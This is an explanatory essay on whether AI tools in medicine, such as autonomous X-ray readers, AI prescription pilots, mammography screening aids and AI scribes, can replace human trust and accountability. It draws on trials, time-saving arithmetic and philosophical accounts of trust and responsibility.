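# Whether AI efficiency can substitute for human trust and responsibility in medicine and other high-stakes work

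## What is being asked, and who is involved in an AI-assisted decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools in medicine are computer programs that take over some of the work of doctors, nurses and clerks. They draft clinical notes, flag patients whose condition is worsening, read X-rays and, in a few pilot programmes, issue prescriptions. Their use has spread quickly. The American Medical Association (AMA), a national organisation of US physicians, reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) that 81% of the physicians it surveyed use AI in their practices. A shortage of radiologists, the doctors who read medical images, adds to the pressure to use AI. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays have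 waited more than 30 days for a report. Software that cleared the normal images within minutes would shorten that queue considerably.

Besides speed and accuracy, patients expect to be able to trust the professional who treats them and to hold that person responsible if a decision turns out badly. If a tool does the work faster and at least as well, what do patients lose when there is no person to trust or hold responsible? The same question applies to lawyers' clients, airline passengers and people who apply for a public benefit.

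### Paperwork, decision support and autonomous action

The answer may well depend on what the tool is for. One of the milder uses is paperwork that software writes and a person signs. AI scribes, for example, now help doctors write the clinical notes of consultations. Jodyn Platt, a health-policy researcher at the University of Michigan, pointed out in a webinar republished by NDTV that a person still signs the note and is accountable for its contents.

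In decision support, a tool advises a clinician, who makes the decision. David Kao, a cardiologist at the University of Colorado, described one kind in the same webinar: algorithms that continuously monitor patients' electronic records and alert the team when someone starts to look worse. He said the alerts are better information for a decision, not decisions in themselves. Other decision-support tools help interpret chest X-rays. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a 296-patient trial in which AI assistance cut the time for interpreting an image by 18.3% and raised the quality scores of the reports.

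An autonomous system is a tool whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. The clearest medical example is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. According to *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, a product page from Sectra, the imaging company that now owns Oxipit, the software identifies adult chest X-rays with no abnormal findings, then reports them and signs them off without a radiologist reading them. All other images go to a radiologist with the suspicious areas marked. This is the vendor's account of what the product can do, and it does not include how many hospitals use it this way. No UK hospital could lawfully do so, because the regulations on medical radiation currently require a human operator to be the final signatory of each report, as Nash and colleagues explain.

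The word "autonomous" on a product or in a press release does not reliably show which of these uses is involved. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the system as autonomous and as the first AI to prescribe routine refills legally. But in the first phase a licensed physician has to review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), issued in May. Physicians were still approving every renewal in October, according to the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026), so the tool has so far been decision support.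 The software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. These early figures come from a limited number of cases and rest on reports by physicians who take part in the programme.

In a second Utah pilot, the same software changes from decision support to an autonomous system after the first 100 patients. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face, grades the acne and picks one of eight creams or gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, the software sends prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them afterwards, each week. From then on, a physician spot-checks at least 10% of them once a month. Whether any tool should work autonomously is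 in dispute, and the AMA adopted a policy in 2026 that AI should assist physicians and not decide autonomously.

Paperwork and decision support also overlap. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* examines a 12-hospital system in which a model drafted X-ray reports for radiologists. A draft report is paperwork, but it also contains a finding, which the radiologist may read before forming a view of the image. In *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to be tested, that a fluent draft changes the physician's job from working out what is wrong to checking an existing explanation.

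### Who controls what

The developer is the organisation that makes the tool. It chooses the data used to train the software and defines what the software should find, and both choices involve judgement as well as technical knowledge. Nash and colleagues note that the profession has no standard definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. For example, one study counted an image as normal only if it showed no chronic changes or anatomical variation, and put images with minor findings in a separate class, "unremarkable".

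Someone also has to set the threshold at which the software calls an image abnormal. A cautious setting raises sensitivity, the share of abnormal images that the software catches, but lowers specificity, the share of normal images that it correctly clears. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99% and specificities of only 28% to 67%, so between a third and nearly three quarters of the normal images still went to a radiologist. Whoever sets the threshold must judge, before any patient arrives, how many missed abnormalities among patients are acceptable for a given saving of time.

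Developers write the contract terms too. Doctronic's terms of service excluded liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah's AI office proposed deleting the exclusion and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It reasoned that the company, through its AI, was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes an ordinary practice to malpractice claims.

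The deployer is the hospital, practice or firm that puts the tool into use. It decides whether to buy the tool, where it fits into daily work, how many staff remain and how much time they get for each case. It can also audit the tool. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that an autonomous tool has cleared, because the usual comparison between readers is no longer possible when no human reads them. In the AMA's survey, 85% of physicians wanted to be consulted or directly involved when their organisations decide whether to adopt AI.

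The clinician usually makes the final decision about an individual patient. Xu and colleagues distinguish final decision authority, which is formal responsibility for the decision, from control, which is the immediate ability to intervene on a particular AI output. A doctor can have full decision authority but very little control.

Patients supply the history and live with the result, but they have the least control. According to Platt, US consent rules differ from state to state, sometimes nobody tells the patient about the AI, and clinics increasingly include consent to it in the general consent form. UK data-protection law gives people the right to opt out of significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and Nash and colleagues expect that hospitals would have to offer that choice in any autonomous service.

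"The regulator" is several bodies with different powers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices but does not regulate the practice of medicine. As a result, one framework covers the tools and another covers clinicians' accountability for using them, according to the Digital Medicine Society's *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era*. States license clinicians and can also choose not to enforce some of their own rules. Utah agreed not to enforce certain provisions of its medical, pharmacy and telehealth laws for its newer pilots, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot. Utah's own medical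 licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it. A regulator can therefore decide whether a human has to review a decision, and regulators in the same state can disagree about it.

Two kinds of insurer are involved. A health insurer decides which care it will pay for, and if it uses AI to do so, it is also a deployer. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reports in *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) that eight US states passed laws in 2026 limiting insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based solely on an automated system's output. A liability insurer covers the clinician, the hospital or the developer against claims, so it has an interest in who signs what.

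Xu and colleagues see a mismatch here. Developers, deployers, administrators and clinicians all influence the decision, but professional accountability and final authority formally stay with the individual physician, who did not design the system and cannot fully inspect it.

### An X-ray that came back clear

In an invented case, a hospital buys an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. The tool is supposed to make reading faster, so managers tighten the radiologists' schedule when it arrives. The tool reports one patient's X-ray as clear. The radiologist on duty looks at it briefly, agrees and signs. Fourteen months later, doctors find that the patient has cancer.

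The case leaves open whether an unhurried radiologist would have seen anything on the first image and whether an earlier diagnosis would have changed what happened to the patient. How we judge it may depend on the answers.

This is decision support, and on paper nothing unusual happened. The developer sold a tool that misses a small share of abnormal images, as every such tool and every radiologist does. The hospital bought it to get through more work. The radiologist had full authority to disagree with the tool but little time to do so. The case is awkward because some of the time saved came out of the radiologist's reading, the step that was supposed to catch the tool's mistakes.

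Suppose the same case had no radiologist. The tool signs the report itself, as ChestLink's vendor describes, and the cancer still turns up after fourteen months. The tool is just as accurate and the patient is no worse off, but if the patient asks "who looked at my X-ray?", the answer is now that no radiologist did.

### Can it do the task, and does that settle the rest?

The original question therefore has two parts, and the first is whether AI can perform the task. Performance means how well a person or tool does something, measured by accuracy, speed, cost or patient outcome. An efficiency gain means the same or better output for less time or money, including the time and money spent on checking and correcting. Studies can answer this part, and for chest X-rays the answer may be yes. The January 2026 review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found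 an average sensitivity of 97.8% for AI across the studies it covered, and reported a range of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists. These figures do not come from a direct comparison, and radiologists' sensitivity depends heavily on their experience and the type of disease.

Even here, much depends on how the task is defined. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the referral and recommends the scan has done more than software that labels the X-ray correctly.

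The other part is whether performing the task settles whom patients can trust and who answers for the result. Reliance is acting on the expectation that a person or tool will work as it should, and calibrated reliance is following a tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To trust someone is to rely on them and expect them to recognise and honour that dependence, so their failure can be a betrayal. Human oversight is review of an AI system by a person with the competence, time and authority to reject its output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice that one's own judgement would have rejected, can undermine this review. Responsibility means that a decision, duty or fault properly belongs to someone. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal obligation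 to compensate for harm. A responsibility gap exists when it seems someone should answer for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible.

Even if an AI is accurate enough, it does not follow that it can replace human responsibility, because accuracy is a rate over many cases and people are responsible for individual ones. At a sensitivity of 97.8%, an AI misses about 22 of every 1,000 abnormal images. A tired radiologist might miss far more, but a low miss rate does not provide any of the patients whose images were missed with an explanation or a person to question.

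An accuracy figure also doesn't establish who is responsible for errors. Suppose that two hospitals run the same tool with the same results. In one, the developer has agreed to answer for missed cancers; in the other, the contract makes the radiologist responsible. Responsibility differs because of these agreements, even though the tool performs identically. At present, autonomous tools mostly lack a settled way to assign responsibility. Nash and colleagues find no established framework for accountability when AI makes the error. Makers of commercial radiology software typically write in their instructions that the professional who uses the device is responsible for all resulting decisions, which is hard to apply when no professional was involved. Some commentators would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital. A name on a document doesn't settle the matter either, since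 each Nolla prescription in Utah carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. A trainee doctor, by contrast, may read X-rays less accurately than the software does but can still be held accountable, because the trainee can explain a decision to the patient and face a disciplinary board.

The second answer can still be yes. Hardly anyone minds that a machine counts the cells in a blood sample and that nobody recounts most samples. For laboratories to reach that point, the machines had to be accurate, but people also had to decide who runs them, who checks them and who deals with a wrong result.

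The AMA's non-binding framework for clinical AI, published in October 2026, treats the two matters separately. As Kallur summarises it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, providers should first ask what shows that the AI can perform the function, then who is responsible for its risks and outcomes. The AMA would assign responsibility according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm. In the X-ray case, those criteria point to several parties. The radiologist had the authority, the hospital controlled the schedule, the developer probably knew most about what the tool misses, and all three could have done something to prevent the harm.

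## Efficiency and performance: what AI has been shown to improve

When people say an AI tool works, they may be referring to any of four measures. For a tool that reads chest X-rays, accuracy is how often it labels an image correctly. Time saved is how many fewer minutes a radiologist spends on each image. Work completed is how many reports the department finishes in a week. Patient outcome is what happens to the patients, such as whether doctors find a cancer while it is still treatable.

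Accuracy, speed, output and patient outcomes can each improve without the others. A more accurate tool saves no time if the radiologist still reads every image as carefully as before. Radiologists who save a few minutes on each image won't produce more reports if they use that time to answer messages. A department can also finish more reports, all of them correct, without changing how long any patient lives. It therefore matters which of the four a study measured, and whether it measured them on real patients.

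### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence that AI can improve accuracy while reducing work. In standard double reading, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

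Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with double reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI support did not raise the rate of false alarms. The gain in detection held across ages and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had yet to grow into the surrounding tissue.

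The trial's main measure, the rate of interval cancers, was closer to a patient outcome. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading, a difference of about one woman in 4,800 that was not statistically significant. The researchers aimed to show that AI support was not much worse than double reading, and had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, just within that limit. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported reading is acceptably safe by this measure, but not whether it prevents interval cancers.

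A higher detection rate also does not prove that fewer women will die. Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, and treating those does not help the woman. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, treats the extra cancers found in MASAI as a hopeful sign because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is a reasonable inference, but the trial covered only one screening round in one country. AJMC, a managed-care journal, also notes that less experienced radiologists might get different results.

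According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a single radiologist read about 90% of the examinations in the AI group, and the reading workload fell by 44.3%. This is close to the 45% fall expected from counting readings. If one radiologist reads 90 of every 100 examinations and two read the other 10, they do 110 readings instead of the 200 required when two radiologists read every examination. The time saved may be smaller, since a radiologist may take longer over an image when no colleague will look at it afterwards.

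Some of the work may also move to follow-up appointments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, cites an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists called back 2.2% of the AI group for further tests and 2.0% of the other group. That is roughly two more appointments for every 1,000 women screened, while about one more cancer was found.

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial supports dropping the second human reader for most women, but it did not test dropping both readers.

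### High scores on simulated patients

MIRA, an AI system from researchers in Dresden, took on a much broader task than reading one kind of image, but no real patient's care depended on it. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes how the team recreated more than 500 real cases in a simulated emergency department, where virtual patients answered questions using the histories in their records. MIRA could choose from over 85,000 possible actions, including asking for more information, ordering laboratory tests and scans, prescribing medicines and admitting the patient. A comparison group of physicians worked through cases with the same tools.

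Across 311 cases, the AI model MIRA had a diagnostic accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for the physicians, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. *Nature* published the study in 2026 alongside one of AMIE, Google's conversational system. AMIE did about as well as 21 primary care physicians, and sometimes better, across 100 invented scenarios, each spanning several visits, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management*.

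A lead of nearly ten percentage points is substantial, especially in reasoning that people often assume only a doctor can do. But the test probably favored the software. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* points out that the simulated patients existed only as text. The physicians could not watch someone walk into the room, press on a sore abdomen or notice that a patient's answers did not fit how ill they looked. The simulated patients also could not reveal anything that nobody had written down at the time.

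More importantly, the study could establish only one of the four measures, accuracy. The records came from real patients whom a hospital had treated long before, so MIRA's orders could not affect their health. Because the study compared MIRA with physicians, it also did not measure how long a physician would need to check MIRA's orders before they took effect. The experts behind both systems say neither is ready for real medicine, according to The Next Web.

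### Better decisions on paper, similar recoveries

A trial at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, followed real patients after they left the clinic. Clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, see the patients. Penda's decision-support tool, AI Consult, uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model checks the patient's electronic record as the officer fills it in and displays a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Red marks a critical concern, but the officer is free to ignore it.

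In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier quality-improvement study at the same clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients recovered better. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a patient returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or more specialised care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which visits were AI-assisted.

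In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and similar odds of an appropriate treatment plan. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the difference because clinics contributed patients very unevenly to the two groups; one clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

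Better decisions may have made so little difference partly because about 98% of patients did not have a treatment failure anyway. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Fourteen days may also be too short for some benefits to appear, and recovery depends on much that happens outside the clinic.

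Some of the improvement may also have been only in the records. The physicians rated what officers had written, and the software let officers copy its suggestions into their notes. An officer who pasted in a well-phrased plan would score better even if the patient went home with the same medicine. Consistent with this, the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers had followed it in full in fewer than one case in five.

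The tool did not save time, since the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. It may have saved a little money. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower in the AI group, although Agweyu and colleagues caution that the full cost of owning such a system would complicate this comparison. The results make a large short-term benefit to patients unlikely in these clinics, which already had fairly high standards, but a modest benefit remains possible.

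### Minutes saved on notes

AI scribes, which work from a recording of the consultation, are meant mainly to save time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) is a randomised trial of two commercial products, Nabla and Microsoft's DAX Copilot, at the University of California, Los Angeles. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) introduced a third product, Abridge, to clinicians at the University of Wisconsin in three randomly chosen waves. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who had adopted a scribe with 6,772 who had not, at five US academic centres. The study was not randomised, and at four of the centres the adopters had opted in. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* used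 simulated consultations rather than real ones.

| Study | Design | Time spent on notes | Related finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Randomised, 238 physicians, real visits | 9.5% less with Nabla; no significant change with DAX | Physicians noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" |
| Afshar and Baumann | Randomised, 66 clinicians, real visits | About 20 minutes less per 8-hour day | No significant change in after-hours work once outliers are excluded |
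| Rotenstein and colleagues | Not randomised, 8,581 clinicians, real visits | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of scheduled patient care | No significant change in after-hours work |
| *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* | Simulated visits | 69.1% less | Whole visit not significantly shorter |

On real visits, a scribe seems to save roughly 15 minutes a day, and some products may save nothing. Physicians in the Los Angeles trial used their scribes in only about a third of visits, so the figures may understate what a regular user would gain. In Rotenstein and colleagues' data, clinicians who used a scribe for at least half their visits spent 27 minutes less on notes, but they chose to use it that often, perhaps because it suited their work.

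Time saved is also only part of what clinicians value. In the Los Angeles trial, users of both products reported somewhat less exhaustion, even though DAX users saved no significant time. The Wisconsin trial found less work exhaustion but no significant gain in professional fulfilment, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Rebecca Mishuris, one of Rotenstein's co-authors, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time savings are probably too small to explain the whole change in burnout. Clinicians may also find it less tiring to talk to a patient without typing.

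These results may not last. Afshar and Baumann warn that the vendor controls the scribe and can update it without notice, so it may behave differently in week 15 than it did in week 2. Their health system therefore tracks the daily figures for sudden changes.

### Counting the time spent on checking

The simulated consultations show how a large saving can shrink. Clinicians spent far less time writing, but they had to review and edit the draft, and the visit as a whole was not significantly shorter. A fair measure has to subtract that work:

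**Net time saved = manual time − (review time + expected correction time)**

Expected correction time is the share of cases that need correcting multiplied by the time one correction takes.

In a hypothetical example, a doctor needs 10 minutes to write a certain kind of report by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes her 3 minutes, and in 10% of cases she finds a problem that takes another 8 minutes to correct. Corrections therefore add an average of 0.8 minutes per report, so she saves 10 − (3 + 0.8), or 6.2 minutes, per report on average, and about three hours over 30 reports.

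Now suppose the tool, the drafts and the error rate stay the same, but she has to vouch for everything in the report. Review then takes 9 minutes because she must check each statement against the patient's record. She saves 10 − (9 + 0.8) = 0.2 minutes per report, or six minutes over 30 reports.

A more accurate tool would hardly help her. Even if it never made a mistake, she would save only one minute, because she can't tell in advance which drafts are correct and would still spend nine minutes reviewing each one. Greater accuracy reduces the time spent on corrections, but most of the possible saving in this example comes from checking less. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes the same problem in practice. Even when the AI writes well, physicians have to spend considerable time verifying the text because they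 are professionally and legally accountable for it.

A serious weakness of the formula is that it counts a missed error as time saved. If the doctor skims each draft for one minute and notices only half of the problems, her apparent saving rises to 8.6 minutes, but the other half stay in the reports. A hospital that measures only minutes would conclude that skimming is the most efficient way to use the tool. The comparison is fair only if the finished reports are at least as good as the ones she used to write by hand. The evidence on whether a clinician's check catches the errors is mixed.

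The formula also covers one report at a time and leaves out the other work the tool creates. *Why we should not mistake accuracy of medical AI for efficiency* (2024) argues that claims about reduced workload define workload too narrowly. Staff have to learn new skills and take on new duties, and someone has to maintain the infrastructure the system runs on. This extra work may be small per report in a hospital that produces thousands of reports a week, but in a small practice it could easily exceed the work saved.

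MASAI shows one way to reduce checking responsibly. The trial cut readings by 44% by removing a human check on most mammograms, and the researchers measured the effect on cancers that screening missed. A hospital that cuts review time because the drafts usually look fine has no such evidence.

### Where the saved time goes

Who benefits from a net time saving depends on how the time is used. One use is to see more patients. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, clinicians who adopted a scribe had 0.49 more visits a week, or about one extra patient every two weeks, which brought in about $167 a month in extra revenue per clinician. None of the five centres had required clinicians to book more. Their total time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes, slightly less than the 16 minutes they saved on notes. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that some of the saved time went to other tasks,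 such as checking documentation, answering patients' messages and dealing with test results, although they did not measure this.

AI can also create work by finding more. Dhruv Khullar asked in *The New England Journal of Medicine* whether AI efficiency will reduce the number of health workers. The Hindustan Times column that takes up his question notes that a tool may shorten each task but prompt more follow-up care. In endoscopy, where a doctor examines the gut with a camera, AI reliably helps doctors find more growths, but most of the extra ones measure 5 mm or less, according to *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas, 2026). The paper cites an analysis in which doctors using AI removed 39% more tissue that turned out not to be a tumour or a forerunner of one. Each removal can lengthen the procedure and add a sample for the pathologist, and finding more growths can lead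 to more repeat examinations in later years. In most of the economic models the paper reviews, the tools are still cost-saving or cost-effective, but the models rely on assumptions about patients' long-term outcomes. Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas consider it unresolved whether the extra findings lead to fewer cancers or deaths.

A clinic could instead use the time for longer or less hurried visits. In interviews with the Wisconsin researchers, patients felt that clinicians using a scribe were more attentive and explained things more clearly. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since the researchers invited 856 people and interviewed 20.

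AI scribes can also save money by replacing staff. After the University of Wisconsin's health system extended its AI scribe to 556 clinicians, the number who used virtual scribes, people who write the notes remotely, fell from 250 to 35. Afshar and Baumann put the savings at $4.4 million, which may be the clearest financial gain in any of these studies.

The deployer usually chooses among these uses, and its choice can affect the checking that the saving depends on. In the invented report-writing example, a manager who sees the 6.2-minute figure might book extra patients to fill the time, much as the managers in the X-ray case tightened the radiologists' schedule. The doctor then has three minutes for each review, even if she thinks she needs more.

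## Trust and reliance: what clinicians and patients place in an AI tool

How long the doctor needs to review an AI draft depends on how far she can rely on the software. If she knew it almost never got a drug dose wrong, she could skim the doses and spend her three minutes on everything else. Her patients rely on the draft too, perhaps without knowing it exists. In everyday language they all trust the software, and an expert group set up by the European Union has written guidelines for "trustworthy AI". Some philosophers think this usage is mistaken, because nobody can trust a tool the way a patient trusts a doctor. If trust were only well-founded reliance, people could trust any sufficiently accurate tool, and a trustworthy doctor would add little.

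### Betrayal and disappointment

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance. To trust people, in her view, is to depend on their goodwill. We give them an opportunity to harm us and feel confident that they won't take it. If they do, they have betrayed us, or at least let us down. Her example of mere reliance is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used him as a clock because his habits were so regular. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down, because they had relied on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them.

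People often keep relying on someone they no longer trust. Baier imagines a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy food there, but they now count on security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They may eat as safely as before, although they no longer trust the shop.

Trust also gives the other person some discretion, within limits. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, even if he meant well. A patient with a cough lets the radiologist decide which shadows on the X-ray matter and expects her to use that discretion for the patient's good.

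In the invented case of the missed cancer, a radiologist who signed the report after barely glancing at the image would arguably have betrayed the patient. One who looked carefully and missed a faint shadow would have disappointed the patient without betraying them. The software missed the same shadow, but it would be odd to accuse it of betrayal. It would be more plausible to accuse the managers who cut the reading time.

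### The argument that nobody can trust a medical AI

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, builds on this distinction. He compares a thief with a patient. The thief has watched a homeowner leave at 9am every Monday for a month, and his burglary depends on her doing it again. The patient has a chronic illness and makes an appointment with the GP who has supported him for 15 years, confident that she will help with his pain. Both men rely on someone, but only the patient trusts anyone. From there, the argument runs roughly as follows:

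1. Trusting someone takes more than expecting them to perform reliably.
2. On the best-known accounts, the extra element is either a motive, such as goodwill, or an obligation that the trusted person can fail to meet.
3. An AI system has no motives, and nobody can sensibly blame it for a failure, so it cannot bear obligations.
4. People can therefore rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.
5. If AI systems come to outperform clinicians at diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment, clinicians ought to defer to them.
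6. Patients will then depend on something they cannot trust for judgements that they used to entrust to a doctor, and medicine will contain less trust.

The conclusion that nobody can trust an AI is a claim about what trust is. Hatherley compares AI to the sun. He is supremely confident that the sun will rise tomorrow, but he does not trust it to. He therefore prefers the term "reliable AI". According to *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, some harsher sceptics call trust in a machine a category error and worry about "ethics washing", the use of moral language to make something look more ethical than it is.

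The prediction that medicine will involve less trust is partly empirical. A loss of trust would matter in practice because, as Hatherley notes, patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to a treatment.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, base a similar view on the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino's idea that clinicians publicly commit themselves to care for the sick and to use their knowledge for the patient's good. A program can calculate how likely a treatment is to succeed, but it cannot make that commitment. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also think that if the evidence shows a tool reduces errors at some task, a clinician who refuses to use it without a good reason is failing professionally.

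### A thermometer, a blood test and a hospital

People rely on thermometers without trusting them in Baier's sense, and nothing seems to be lost. Hatherley likewise thinks that if AI remained a tool like a thermometer or a stethoscope, it would have little effect on trust, because patients would still trust the doctor who interprets the reading. The fact that people can only rely on a tool is therefore not an objection to it.

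A blood test is a harder case for his argument. When a laboratory analyser shows that a patient's potassium is dangerously high, the doctor cannot confirm the number by examining the patient, and she would be foolish to prefer her own hunch. She might order a second test, but otherwise she defers to the machine. If deferring to a machine were enough to remove trust from the relationship, laboratory medicine should have done so long ago, and it doesn't appear to have.

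One reason may be that the analyser only measures the potassium, and the doctor still decides what the result means for the patient and what to do about it. Laboratory staff have also agreed to calibrate the machine and deal with wrong results. An AI that made the diagnosis and chose the treatment would leave the doctor much less to decide. Hatherley's prediction is therefore most plausible for systems that take over most of the clinical judgement, and much less plausible for a tool that clears normal X-rays.

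A hospital is not a person and has no feelings towards its patients, but it makes sense for a patient to feel betrayed by a hospital that hid a surgical error. Hatherley deliberately leaves trust in institutions aside, and *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the question of whether institutions can be trusted as open. Some philosophers hold that people can only rely on institutions and devices, rather than trust them, because an institution's goals and a device's functions are not human motives. Others argue that organisations can deserve trust.

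If organisations can deserve trust, then software's lack of feelings cannot be the only reason to deny it trust. But a hospital has staff who can make a promise in its name, admit that they broke it and change how the hospital works. Software has people who can do this for it only if someone has arranged it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* therefore treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. That seems the most natural way to understand patients who say they trust a hospital's AI.

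### Trust without goodwill

Goodwill may be the wrong requirement for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out that we seem to trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but doesn't trust the victim.

Katherine Hawley holds that to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to do it. The commitment may simply come with their role, and they don't have to act from goodwill or any other particular motive. A surgeon who privately dislikes a patient is still trustworthy if she operates as carefully as her commitment requires.

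If Hawley is right, Hatherley's conclusion still mostly holds, but the reason he gives for it is poor. An AI system has not committed to doing anything. Its developer may have made a commitment in a contract, and a hospital may have made one by telling patients that it tests its tools. Patients could then trust the developer and the hospital to keep their word, and merely rely on the software. How much this offers patients depends on what they have been promised, and a developer whose instructions make the professional responsible for every decision has promised them very little.

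Hawley's theory also has critics. The encyclopedia describes a sailor whose ship had sunk. The rescuers had a duty to save officers first, but the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the enlisted men struggled in the water, so the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore that duty. They followed it, and he felt betrayed. If he really did trust them, people can trust others to do something they have no commitment to do. It's hard to see how this would show that people can trust software, though, since the sailor was counting on the rescuers to respond to his need.

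Other philosophers define trust so that it can apply to machines. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, cites Mark Coeckelbergh's view that an artificial agent is trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed and expected to do. Taken literally, this would make an inaccurate but well-advertised product trustworthy. A more useful definition treats trust as reliance with little monitoring or control, which distinguishes a doctor who skims an AI draft from one who checks every line. *Trust in Medical AI*, which discusses diabetes apps, proposes separate kinds of trust for relationships between humans and those between humans and AI. Both kinds involve reliance, vulnerability and ethical principles, but the ethical side differs.

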